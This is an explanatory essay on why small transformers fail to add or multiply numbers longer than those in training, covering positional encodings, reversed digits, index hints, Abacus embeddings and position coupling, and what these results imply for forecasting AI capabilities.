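# What arithmetic length-generalization failures reveal about forecasting reasoning capabilities

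## Long addition as a test of whether a model has learned a rule

Length generalization is a model's ability to solve problems longer than any in its training data, such as adding two 20-digit numbers after training on sums of at most 10 digits. Researchers have studied it mostly in transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, often using addition as the task. Transformers that add short numbers perfectly have often failed when the numbers grew by only a few digits. But when researchers changed how they wrote the numbers or marked the positions of the digits, the same kind of model added numbers far longer than any it had trained on. People who forecast AI capabilities have drawn opposite lessons from these results, and judging those lessons takes some knowledge of how a transformer adds.

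### How a transformer reads and writes a number

A transformer works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary prose a token is often a word or part of a word, but models differ in how they split numbers. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, report that Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's open GPT models and the newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. In that larger vocabulary, the entry for 153 doesn't indicate that it is one less than 154, so the model has to learn this from the text in which the tokens occur.

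How digits are grouped also affects arithmetic performance. GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, so 4999 becomes 499 followed by 9 (Bie, Dick and colleagues, *AI-rithmetic*, 2026). A person would group from the right and write 4,999. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic when Singh and Strouse used commas to force grouping from the right (*Tokenization counts*, 2024).

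A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention lets each position gather information from other positions. When the transformer is about to write the hundreds digit of a sum, it uses attention to fetch the hundreds digit of each operand from the question. The number of layers stays the same whether the operands have three digits or three hundred.

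Attention alone conveys little about word order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, which tells the model where each token stands in the sequence. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared the common kinds in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. An absolute encoding labels the tokens as first, second, third and so on, while a relative encoding supplies the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding, which Llama uses, rotates the vectors by an angle proportional to position, so that attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Designers can also leave the encoding out, because a model that can attend only to earlier tokens can still work out their order. The choice affects arithmetic. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues point out in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) that a model with absolute labels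 has to learn addition separately for each position, and training on five-digit numbers gives it no practice with a sixth digit.

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right, processing all the text so far to produce each new token. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, observe that this repetition acts as an outer loop around a network that has no loops of its own. A model can use the loop to work through a long procedure by writing intermediate steps, but if it writes only the answer, it must compute the first digit in a single pass through its layers.

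### Column addition and the carry

School addition runs in the opposite direction. One lines up the numbers at their right-hand ends, adds the units, writes down the last digit of the total, carries a 1 if the total is 10 or more, and moves left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, give the rule in symbols. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let $t_i$ be the sum of the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry coming into it, with $c_0 = 0$. Then

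$$T_i = t_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor$$

where $s_i$ is the digit of the answer in that column. For 147 + 255, the units give 12 (write 2, carry 1), the tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 (write 0, carry 1) and the hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402. For two numbers the whole rule fits in a table of 200 entries: ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry.

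Now compare two sums:

4999 + 5000 = 9999

4999 + 5001 = 10000

The questions differ only in their last digit. In the first, every column adds to 9 and nothing carries, so the answer is 9999. In the second, the units add to 10, which causes a carry in every column and makes the answer 10000. A model that writes from left to right has to choose between 9 and 1 for its first digit, and only the last digit of the question determines which is correct. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), who worked with binary numbers in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, say that because of jumps like this, a model cannot handle new sums by smoothly interpolating between ones it has seen.

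Such cases are rare among random sums, though, because the carry out of a column depends on the digits further right only if the column's own digits add to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. A model that looks only one column ahead will therefore get most first digits right. Baeumel and colleagues found signs of this shortcut in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two openly available models with single-digit tokens. They calculated that a one-column lookahead gets the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time, close to the models' scores of 94.6% to 98.0%. That calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, but 9 is the most common, and accounting for this lowers the figure to about 95%, slightly below Gemma's score. Both models had trouble with the first digit when the middle column added to 9 and little trouble otherwise, which is more persuasive evidence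 of the shortcut.

### Why length is a good test

Addition is a practical test of whether a model has learned a rule, because the rule is known exactly and a short program can generate as many new problems as needed and check every answer. Memorizing the answers also quickly becomes infeasible as the numbers get longer. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Jelassi and colleagues note that integers of 15 digits or more almost never appear in print, so text from the internet would give a model few examples to memorize.

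Saul Kripke pointed out that any finite list of sums fits both addition and a rule that matches addition up to some size but gives different answers beyond it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this philosophical puzzle to language models. If a model has seen sums of up to ten digits and gets eleven-digit sums wrong, its errors are consistent with its training data, but it hasn't continued the pattern the way people do.

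Such a model may have learned neither a table of sums nor the rule for addition. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained small models on sums of every length up to a limit except one. The models did well on new sums of the lengths they were trained on but poorly on the length left out. A person who can add four-digit and six-digit numbers can also add five-digit numbers.

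A wrong answer on a long sum can also have more than one cause. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) splits addition into finding the two digits that belong together and adding them along with the carry. The adding involves the same few cases at any length, but finding the right digits gets harder as the numbers grow. So a model can fail at 20 digits even if it has learned how to carry. A length test therefore works best alongside other checks. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) mentions replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols and swapping the two numbers to see whether the answer changes. Models that were good at ordinary addition have done badly on both.

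Test problems are *in distribution* when they are of the same kind and length as the training problems, and *out of distribution* otherwise. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for instance, models train on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are tested out of distribution on lengths from 20 to 60. *Exact-match accuracy* is the share of answers in which every digit is right. It is a harsh measure, because an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as one with every digit wrong. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that more than 90% of errors on 100-digit sums were single-digit mistakes, leaving aside two models that had failed almost entirely.

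The *extension factor* is the longest length a model solves reliably divided by the longest length it trained on. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 40 digits and reached more than 98% accuracy at 100 digits, a factor of 2.5; they put earlier results at between 1.0 and 1.5. Comparing these factors requires some care because the 2.5 comes from the best of ten training runs, and other runs that did just as well on short sums did much worse on long ones. Jelassi and colleagues had already reached a factor of 3, with a model that trained on five digits and scored 98.3% at 15 digits and 18.2% at 20. But that model produced all the digits of its answer at once, so it didn't have to produce the first digit before the others.

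### Three settings that arguments often mix

Much of the confusion about whether AI can add comes from combining results from different settings. Laboratory studies mostly train small models from scratch. The smallest model used by Lee and colleagues has about 10.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial chatbot. The advantage of training from scratch is that researchers know every sum in the training data, so they can be certain that a test problem is longer than any the model has seen.

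There is no such certainty with general-purpose models, which learn from broad text before further refinement. Bie and colleagues asked several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for sums of one to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the longest sum in GPT-5's training data, so outsiders can't calculate an extension factor for it or say which lengths are out of distribution.

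General-purpose models can do much better at long addition when they write out steps or use tools. The written steps are called a scratchpad or chain of thought, and developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long ones. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) includes a T5 model (a Google language model) trained on sums of up to five digits without explanations. It was perfect at those lengths and failed beyond six digits. A model that instead saw five worked examples in its prompt and wrote out its steps still got around 60% right with numbers of up to 14 digits. Tools help more. Of the systems Bie and colleagues tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution avoided the steep decline, usually by writing a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the script or from miscopying the result.

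Written steps do not always help, and they change which sums are hard. In the Kripke-inspired study, Qwen3-32B added 35-digit numbers correctly 26% of the time when answering directly, 14% with a chain of thought and 39% when the prompt supplied an explicit column-by-column rule. For the other four models, supplying the rule almost always produced worse results than the better of the two simpler prompts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model that writes out its working. They scored 96.8% to 100% on sums with a long chain of carries, which are difficult to answer directly. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits merely suggest a carry.

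The distinction between direct answers and written steps is also less clear than the labels imply. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) describes a model that gave a long reply to 76% of the questions in two standard mathematics tests when asked only for the final answer. In a sample of 80 of these long replies, all contained reasoning.

Users of the forecasting site Manifold predicted whether any language model trained without large number arithmetic would generalize to large numbers by 2026. The question seemed to describe a laboratory setting, but its creator allowed models that reason at length and tried Claude Opus on 100-digit arithmetic before resolving it as "yes" in January 2026. That is a reasonable test of what Claude Opus can do, but it cannot show that the model was trained without long sums, as the question required.

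### Early results

Neural networks had trouble with addition before transformers existed, but some succeeded. In 2015 Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever built the Neural GPU, which learned binary addition and applied it to numbers longer than those it was trained on. Because its design was specialised, it remained unclear whether general-purpose architectures could do the same.

In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) tested this systematically. They generated two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics, then wrote separate tests for interpolation (new questions of familiar difficulty) and extrapolation (larger numbers, more terms, deeper nesting). Their transformer averaged 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation. The models coped well with adding and subtracting larger numbers than they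 had seen in training, but failed completely when asked to add *more* numbers. The transformer also summed a string of ones correctly when there were six or fewer, but answered 6 for seven ones, even though it could add longer lists of much larger, varied numbers.

Two years later, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) focused on length in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. They trained versions of T5 with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, the three larger versions all scored zero at 20 digits. Extra data did not fix the problem. A 770-million-parameter model trained on 30 digits got between 20% and 50% right at 60 digits, whether it had seen a hundred thousand examples or ten million. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that "neither larger models, more compute, nor more data can solve" the problem.

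Their own figures were less clear-cut. When models trained on up to 50 digits were tested on 60, accuracy was 0.4% for the smallest model, 86.2% for the next, 44.2% for the third and 98.8% for the largest. The last figure could support the expectation that scale would solve the problem. The zeros at 20 digits could count against it, as could the gap of only ten digits between the longest training examples and the test.

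By 2024 Zhou, Alon and colleagues had trained a transformer on numbers of up to 40 digits and got it to add 100-digit numbers. They did this by changing the positional encoding and the way the numbers were written. The model had 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest T5 in the 2021 experiment. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the zero scores in 2021 that transformers could never add such long numbers, or that only a much bigger model could.

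Because this failure proved temporary, forecasters should perhaps give less weight to the next one, though the repair was designed around the rule of addition by people who already knew it, and for many tasks that matter nobody can write the rule down. Forecasters might also have predicted both the failure and the repair by looking closely at how transformers handle position. If so, their mistake was to rely on the scores alone.

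## Why small models fail to add longer numbers, and what repaired them

Small transformers fail on longer sums mainly because they fail to match up digits that belong in the same column, and because they have to write the answer from the left while the carries come from the right. Researchers learned this mostly by trying repairs. If a change only helps a model line up the digits, and the model then adds longer numbers correctly, misalignment must have been part of the problem.

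### Lining up the columns

A model with absolute encodings has to learn each column separately. Jelassi and colleagues measured the effect by training models with different encodings on sums of up to five digits, and all of them scored 100% on new sums of that size. With absolute encodings, the best model got 3.1% of six-digit sums right, and every model scored zero at ten digits. With relative encodings, the model mentioned earlier that reached 15 digits scored 99.9% at ten, and no model did better than 21.3% at 20.

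Other models with relative encodings did much worse. When Jelassi and colleagues enlarged the transformer that had scored 97.2% at 15 digits, its score fell to 47.3%. A model that reused its layers and had a different relative encoding scored 22.5% at ten digits and zero at 15. So although absolute encodings were enough to cause failure, replacing them did not always fix the problem.

The layout of the sums also helped the relative encodings. Jelassi and colleagues padded the short training numbers with blank tokens to the width of the longest test numbers. When the two numbers had the same length, this kept digits in the same column equally far apart in short and long sums, so a rule based on distance still applied. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, put the padding on the left, which keeps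 the columns aligned even for numbers of unequal length. They trained on five digits and tested on as many as 50. Accuracy declined gradually with length, then dropped abruptly at 50 digits, where the numbers filled the whole width and left no blank tokens between them. Blank tokens had always separated the two numbers in training, and the model had apparently come to rely on them.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data could replace a better encoding. They kept the absolute encoding and added the same number of zeros to the right of both numbers, so that digits appeared in every position during training. The model scored above 99.9% on new sums of this kind but still failed on longer sums without the added zeros. Most of its errors on ten-digit sums were in the units digit, which seems the easiest to get right. In the training data, a sum with digits in the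 high positions always ended in zeros, and the model had learned that pattern along with the arithmetic.

Numbers in ordinary text aren't padded, so the distance between matching digits grows with the length of the numbers. When a model adds longer numbers than it trained on, it therefore faces new positions and new distances together. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two by keeping the length of the text fixed and changing only the distance. They trained models to copy tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 places, then tested them on other delays. Outside the trained range, rotary encoding, the usual choice in large language models, did worst, and models with no positional encoding did best. For addition, Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that a well-chosen encoding beat having none, so the best encoding seems to depend on the task.

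### Writing the answer backwards

The first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the rightmost column, and *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes ordinary notation as misaligned with left-to-right prediction.

Lee and colleagues reversed the digits of the answer, so that 128 + 367 = 495 became 128 + 367 = 594. The model now writes the units first, and each further digit depends only on one column and the carry into it, which the model can work out from what it has already written. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which studies models that can fill in tokens in any order, explains how this works in the awkward case, a column whose two digits add to 9. An answer digit of 0 in that column means that a carry came in and another goes out, while a 9 means there was no carry. A chain of carries such as the one in 4999 + 5001 therefore becomes a series of short steps, each of which needs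 only the column before.

The small models that Lee and colleagues trained on ordinary notation never reached 100% accuracy, even at lengths seen in training. Models trained with the answer's digits reversed did, and needed fewer examples. But reversal alone did not help the models add longer numbers, because they still used absolute position encodings and so had no way to handle a new column.

When Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared the two orders in models with better encodings, reversed digits gave better results on long sums every time. But with the best encoding, a model trained on up to 40 digits in ordinary order still performed well up to about 60 digits before declining.

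In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add four numbers of up to three digits each, and their results complicate the case for reversal. The models learned the thousands digit first and worked down to the units, even when they wrote the units first. They also trained faster when they wrote the answer in ordinary order.

This happens because the leading digit of an input number is correlated with the leading digit of the answer. Every other digit of the answer is independent of any single input digit, and a correlation appears only once the model has some idea of the carry. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit of each answer with a random one. The models then never learned the lower digits, where their error rate stayed near the 90% expected from guessing.

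The result suggests that a model won't necessarily learn the school method just because the format makes it convenient. The experiment measured how fast models learn sums of a fixed size, so it doesn't show that reversal is useless for longer numbers.

### Index hints and randomised positions

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues took a more direct route to alignment in 2023 by writing a label in front of every digit. With hints and reversed digits, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes

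a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9

After writing *a* in the answer, the model looks for the earlier *a*'s and reads the digit after each, which gives 6 and 1, so it writes 7. After *b* it finds 7 and 6, so it writes 3 and carries 1. After *c* it finds 5 and 3, adds the carry and writes 9. Looking up an earlier copy of the current token and reading what came next is a common attention pattern in language models, and it works at any distance. With hints, models trained on 30 digits reached 45.

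Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that without the hints, none of the four encodings they tried worked on longer sums, and two failed even at 40 digits, which was within the training range. When models trained on ten digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often picked a digit next to the one they should have added. The researchers then wrote the matching digits side by side so that the model didn't have to find them in the question, but it began putting its results one place off in the answer instead.

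Longer sums need more hint labels, including some that shorter training sums would not use. Zhou, Alon and colleagues therefore kept an ordered list of 102 symbols and started each training sum at a random point in it, so a model that never saw more than 40 digits still practised with all the symbols. They also used an earlier idea called randomised positional encoding, which numbers the tokens with increasing numbers drawn at random from a range larger than any test would need, rather than 1, 2, 3. The high positions in a long sum were therefore not new to the model.

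The last ingredient was FIRE, a relative encoding. It adds a term to the attention between positions $i$ and $j$, where $j$ is the earlier one:

$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \log(cx+1)$$

Here $f$ is a small learned network, and $c$ and $L$ are learned numbers. The distance $i-j$ is never greater than $i$, so the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the text becomes, and the inputs to $f$ stay in the same range.

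Together these changes extended addition from 40 digits to 100, but their effects depended on how they were combined. Randomised positions helped FIRE substantially and made another relative encoding worse. The length of the training sums also mattered. The same recipe gave no extension after training on 10 digits, but reached 25 digits after training on 20, 45 after 30, and 100 after 40, so the extension factor rose from 1 to 2.5. Model size mattered much less. A model with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than one with 268 million.

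### Abacus embeddings

Index hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write the labels as well as the digits. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, moved the labels out of the text and into the positional encoding. They write all numbers with the units first and count the digits of each number from 1. Symbols such as the plus sign get 0. For the sum above:

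| Token | 6 | 7 | 5 | + | 1 | 6 | 3 | = | 7 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each label has its own learned vector, which the model adds to the digit's vector. All the units digits therefore share one label vector, all the tens digits share another, and the model can use these shared vectors to find the digits in a column. McLeish and colleagues call the label vectors Abacus embeddings.

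If the count always started at 1, this would fail like any absolute encoding, because a model trained on 20 digits would never have seen label 21. McLeish and colleagues therefore start the count at a random number between 1 and $k$ during training, usually with $k = 100$. If the count starts at 58, the units digits all get 58, the tens 59 and the hundreds 60. The model learns that digits with the same label go together, and it trains on labels far above 20. In testing, the count always starts at 1.

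Models trained this way on numbers of up to 20 digits, for one day on a single graphics card, got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right. Two changes to the architecture helped. The first, input injection, feeds the original question back in at every layer, which cut errors on longer sums roughly in half. The second was to run a block of eight layers twice instead of stacking 16 different ones, so that the model repeats the same operations, as in column addition. With both changes, average accuracy on sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9% to 99.1%, and the looped model had about half as many parameters as the 16-layer one.

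McLeish and colleagues also used a task without arithmetic to test whether the embeddings help with alignment. The model receives two strings of zeros, one of which contains a single 1, and must output a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same position. Abacus embeddings improved the performance of every architecture tested, which is fairly direct evidence that alignment was the obstacle.

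The offsets also limit how long a sum the models can add. A model trained on $n$-digit numbers with starting points up to $k$ encounters labels only up to $k + n - 1$, and it can't use labels it hasn't trained on. With $n = 20$ and $k = 101$, the highest label is 120, and McLeish and colleagues report accuracy of 95% or more at 120 digits, 6 times the training length. With $n = 30$ and $k = 175$, the highest label is 204, or 6.8 times the training length, which is the largest factor they report. These factors therefore depend heavily on $k$, which the researchers chose. A larger $k$ would allow longer sums, but the highest labels come up rarely in training and the models had trouble using them.

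### Position coupling

*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) proposed nearly the same idea at about the same time. The method pads 653 + 49 to 653 + 049, writes the answer, 0702, backwards as 2070, and gives digits in the same column the same position number. For example, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 might all get 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 would then get 7. The starting number is again random in training.

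A one-layer model trained on up to 30 digits reached 200 digits, the longest sum its position numbers allowed, with median accuracy above 95%. Models trained on ten digits reached 70, and those trained on 20 reached 135. These models had also trained with position numbers high enough for 200 digits, so familiarity with the position numbers was necessary but not sufficient. Cho and colleagues also tested index hints, using their own reconstruction because the original code was unavailable. The models with hints got no further than 50 digits.

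Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer is enough in principle. A transformer with one layer and two attention heads (parts of a layer that each direct attention separately) can add numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where $d$ is the length of the vectors inside the network. Vectors of length 57 would do for numbers of about a million digits. A proof like this shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. So Cho and colleagues looked inside a trained model and found attention patterns that closely resembled the ones in the proof. One head attended to the two digits in the current column. The other attended to the two digits in the column before and to the answer digit already written there, which is enough to work out the carry.

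Models with one to five layers did about equally well, and a six-layer model did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that the six-layer model's extra capacity let it learn a shortcut that works only at the training lengths.

Cho and colleagues leave it to future work to find such groupings automatically when nobody can specify them in advance. Multiplication is already harder to label this way.

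### How far each repair extended addition

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) collects the earlier results. In one of these, Shen and colleagues (2023) put random spaces between the digits so that a model could not rely on fixed positions, which let it add numbers one digit longer. Hou and colleagues doubled the length by having the model write out intermediate steps. The table combines their list with the other results above.

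| Year | Study | Main change | Digits in training | Digits reached | Extension factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lee and colleagues | Reversed answer | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | Kazemnejad and colleagues | No positional encoding, reversed digits | 8 | 9 | 1.125 |
| 2023 | Shen and colleagues | Random spaces, reversed digits | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | Zhou, Bradley and colleagues | Index hints | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
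| 2023 | Jelassi and colleagues | Relative encoding, padding, all digits at once | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 2024 | Zhou, Alon and colleagues | FIRE, randomised positions, index hints, reversed digits | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | Hou and colleagues | Written steps | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 2024 | McLeish and colleagues | Abacus embeddings | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| 2024 | Cho and colleagues | Position coupling | 30 | 200 | 6.7 |
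| 2024 | Sabbaghi and colleagues | Relative encoding, padding, all digits at once | 5 | up to 50 | up to 10 |

The results in the last column are not comparable enough to rank. The factor of 10 includes lengths at which accuracy had already fallen. The models behind that figure and those of Jelassi and colleagues produced all the digits at once. Both Zhou groups reported the best of ten runs, whereas Cho and colleagues reported the median of eight. McLeish and colleagues found that all five of their models remained accurate at 120 digits.

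Researchers achieved the rise from 1 to 6 within about a year by building more and more of the structure of addition into the model or its data, so the rise also does not mean that ordinary transformers were getting better at addition. According to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, from June 2026, standard transformers still struggle with longer binary sums unless they have explicit index hints.

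### Identical training scores, different results

Even the best training recipe in early 2024 gave unreliable results on longer sums. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy at the lengths used in training. On longer sums, according to McLeish and colleagues' description of these results, accuracy ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. It also depended heavily on the order of the training data and on when training stopped. Neither larger models nor standard techniques for preventing overfitting noticeably reduced the variation.

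Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the exercise with hundreds of random seeds. They trained models on reversed sums of up to 35 digits with index hints, then tested them on adding 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

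The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed. One-layer models always failed at 40 digits, despite perfect scores at the training lengths. One layer is enough with position coupling, so the minimum number of layers depends on how the model receives the positions.

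A perfect in-distribution score is almost no help in predicting how a model will do on longer problems, because the runs that generalised and the runs that didn't had the same score. The model has to be tested on longer problems, and one run's result is weak evidence of how the next run of the same recipe will do.

For some of the results above, researchers also used long sums to choose which saved version of each model to evaluate. Cho and colleagues chose by error on 200-digit sums, and Sabbaghi and colleagues used a small set of long sums. The models didn't train on these sums, but nobody could have made the same choice from short sums alone.

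### Failure in stages

Several different faults can also produce the same low score on longer sums. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated these faults in tiny models with one or two layers. The models trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which cover all 200 entries in the addition table, so their failures on three-digit sums were not caused by a missing rule for any column.

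The first fault was sensitivity to the layout of the digits rather than to larger values. A model with absolute position encodings got 92% of two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% when Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero, so that 49 + 07 became 049 + 007. Simplified versions of position coupling and Abacus embeddings did not raise the score noticeably. Only training on the new layout did, raising it to 44% but somewhat reducing accuracy on the original sums. These results are compatible with the larger studies, whose models trained on many different lengths and so had no single layout to rely on.

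Once the model was familiar with the layout, a second fault appeared in the hundreds digit. In a sum of two numbers below 100, that digit is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column carries. The model had learned to treat it as a carry signal rather than as an ordinary digit. Extra examples aimed at this mistake corrected the model's preference at the hundreds place, but the same amount of repeated ordinary data did not.

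Overall accuracy was still below 5% because the model now often got the top two digits right but the lower digits wrong. Examples that paired correct upper digits with the correct ending raised accuracy to 54–70%, depending on the carries, compared with 31–42% for a matched set of other data. Most remaining errors were in the tens digit, and a final set of examples targeting them raised the larger model's accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

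Each of Shintani's repairs added training data to correct one fault, so the repairs are better evidence of why a model fails than of how to get one to add 100-digit numbers. The final score alone would have been misleading at several points. Fixing the layout left accuracy on true three-digit sums near zero, and fixing the hundreds digit left it almost as low, although each fix removed a real obstacle.

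Shintani also examined the usual test of generalisation, which holds back a random fifth of the examples. A simple procedure that only looked up column rules it had already seen scored 100% on this test with two-digit sums, because the other four fifths still contained every rule. When Shintani instead held back all the sums with long chains of carries, the same procedure scored zero.

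## Multiplication and the search for a general repair

The changes that helped transformers add longer numbers than they were trained on did not do the same for multiplication. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with relative position encodings to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. The models scored about 99% or better on new problems of that size, but zero when a six-digit number was multiplied by a three-digit one. With a one- or two-digit multiplier, the best score at six digits was 16.9%, and every model scored zero at seven.

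### What each digit of a product depends on

In column addition, a column holds two digits and a carry of at most 1, however long the numbers are. In multiplication, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the rule in symbols. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Then

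$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

where $s_k$ is the sum of the partial products that belong in column $k$, $r_k$ is the carry out of that column (with $r_{-1} = 0$) and $c_k$ is the digit of the answer. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

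The middle column of a product of two four-digit numbers contains four partial products. For two 100-digit numbers it contains 100, and the carry can have three digits. So the computation needed for a single digit grows with the length of the numbers, but the model's number of layers doesn't. A model that writes only the answer also has to store its partial products in the vectors at earlier positions in the text and retrieve them later. The running sum $\hat{c}_k$ makes this easier, because it contains all the information from earlier columns that is needed to compute the next one.

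### Priming with a few long examples

Jelassi and colleagues first tried retraining a finished model on products of 35-digit and three-digit numbers. This worked, but it took about 1,000 long examples, and afterwards the model could no longer multiply five-digit numbers. Mixing a few long examples into the training data from the start, which they call priming, worked better. With 50 long examples among 5,000, the model scored close to 100% at both lengths. With fewer than 25, it did not learn the long problems. The number of long examples needed grew much more slowly than the training set, from 30 for a set of 1,000 to 100 for a set of 100,000.

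It is debatable whether this is extrapolation. Fifty examples seem far too few to teach 35-digit multiplication from nothing, so the model must be reusing something it learned from the short problems. Priming also changed how the models learned those short problems: they picked up several digits of the answer at once, where unprimed models had learned them one at a time. (The figure of 50 flatters the method a little. By Jelassi and colleagues' description, these are 50 fixed 35-digit numbers, each multiplied by freshly drawn three-digit numbers, and the model worked through about 75,000 long problems before it succeeded.)

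When Jelassi and colleagues primed a model with 35-digit numbers, it learned to multiply numbers of that length but of no other new length. A model primed only with even lengths learned only the even lengths. To cover every length from six to 35 digits, they had to include examples of each, 500 in all, which brought accuracy above 95% throughout. The gaps at odd lengths resemble the one Lee and colleagues found in addition when they left a single length out of training. A year later, Hou and colleagues, a group that includes Jelassi, wrote that earlier work on multiplication, including priming, had not achieved length generalization.

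So priming is better described as a way to learn, with few examples, a length that the developer already knows will matter. It is still relevant to forecasting, because a score of zero at 35 digits looks like a serious barrier, but 50 well-chosen numbers were enough to remove it.

### What standard training misses

Bai and colleagues studied a more basic failure, in which the test problems were the same length as the training problems. They trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, written with the units first. A two-layer model and a 12-layer model each got fewer than 1% of the answers entirely right, although about 80% of the individual digits were correct. The two-layer model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and eventually the third-lowest, but never learned the four in the middle, which depend on the most partial products.

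The same two-layer model scored 100% when Bai and colleagues trained it with *implicit chain of thought*, an existing method that gradually removes written steps from the training examples. At first, each example includes the working between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, this would be 48, then 360, then the running total 408. After every pass through the data, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the working, so the model has to compute the missing steps internally. By the end, only the question and the answer remain.

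Bai and colleagues found that the successful model had solved the storage problem. In the first layer, each attention head typically attends to one digit from each factor, and the model stores information about their product at the current position. When the model later writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the few positions that hold the products it needs. For the hundreds digit, these include $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. The researchers could also recover the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ from the model's internal vectors with a simple linear formula, which was much less accurate for the failed model. In the successful model, the representations of the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, while those in the failed model showed no obvious pattern.

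If the model was missing only the running sum, training it to track that sum should be enough. Bai and colleagues added a second term to the training loss, which increased when the correct running sum, $\hat{c}_k$, could not be read from the output of two attention heads. With this extra loss and no written steps, a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that the architecture could do the task and that ordinary training had settled on a poor solution.

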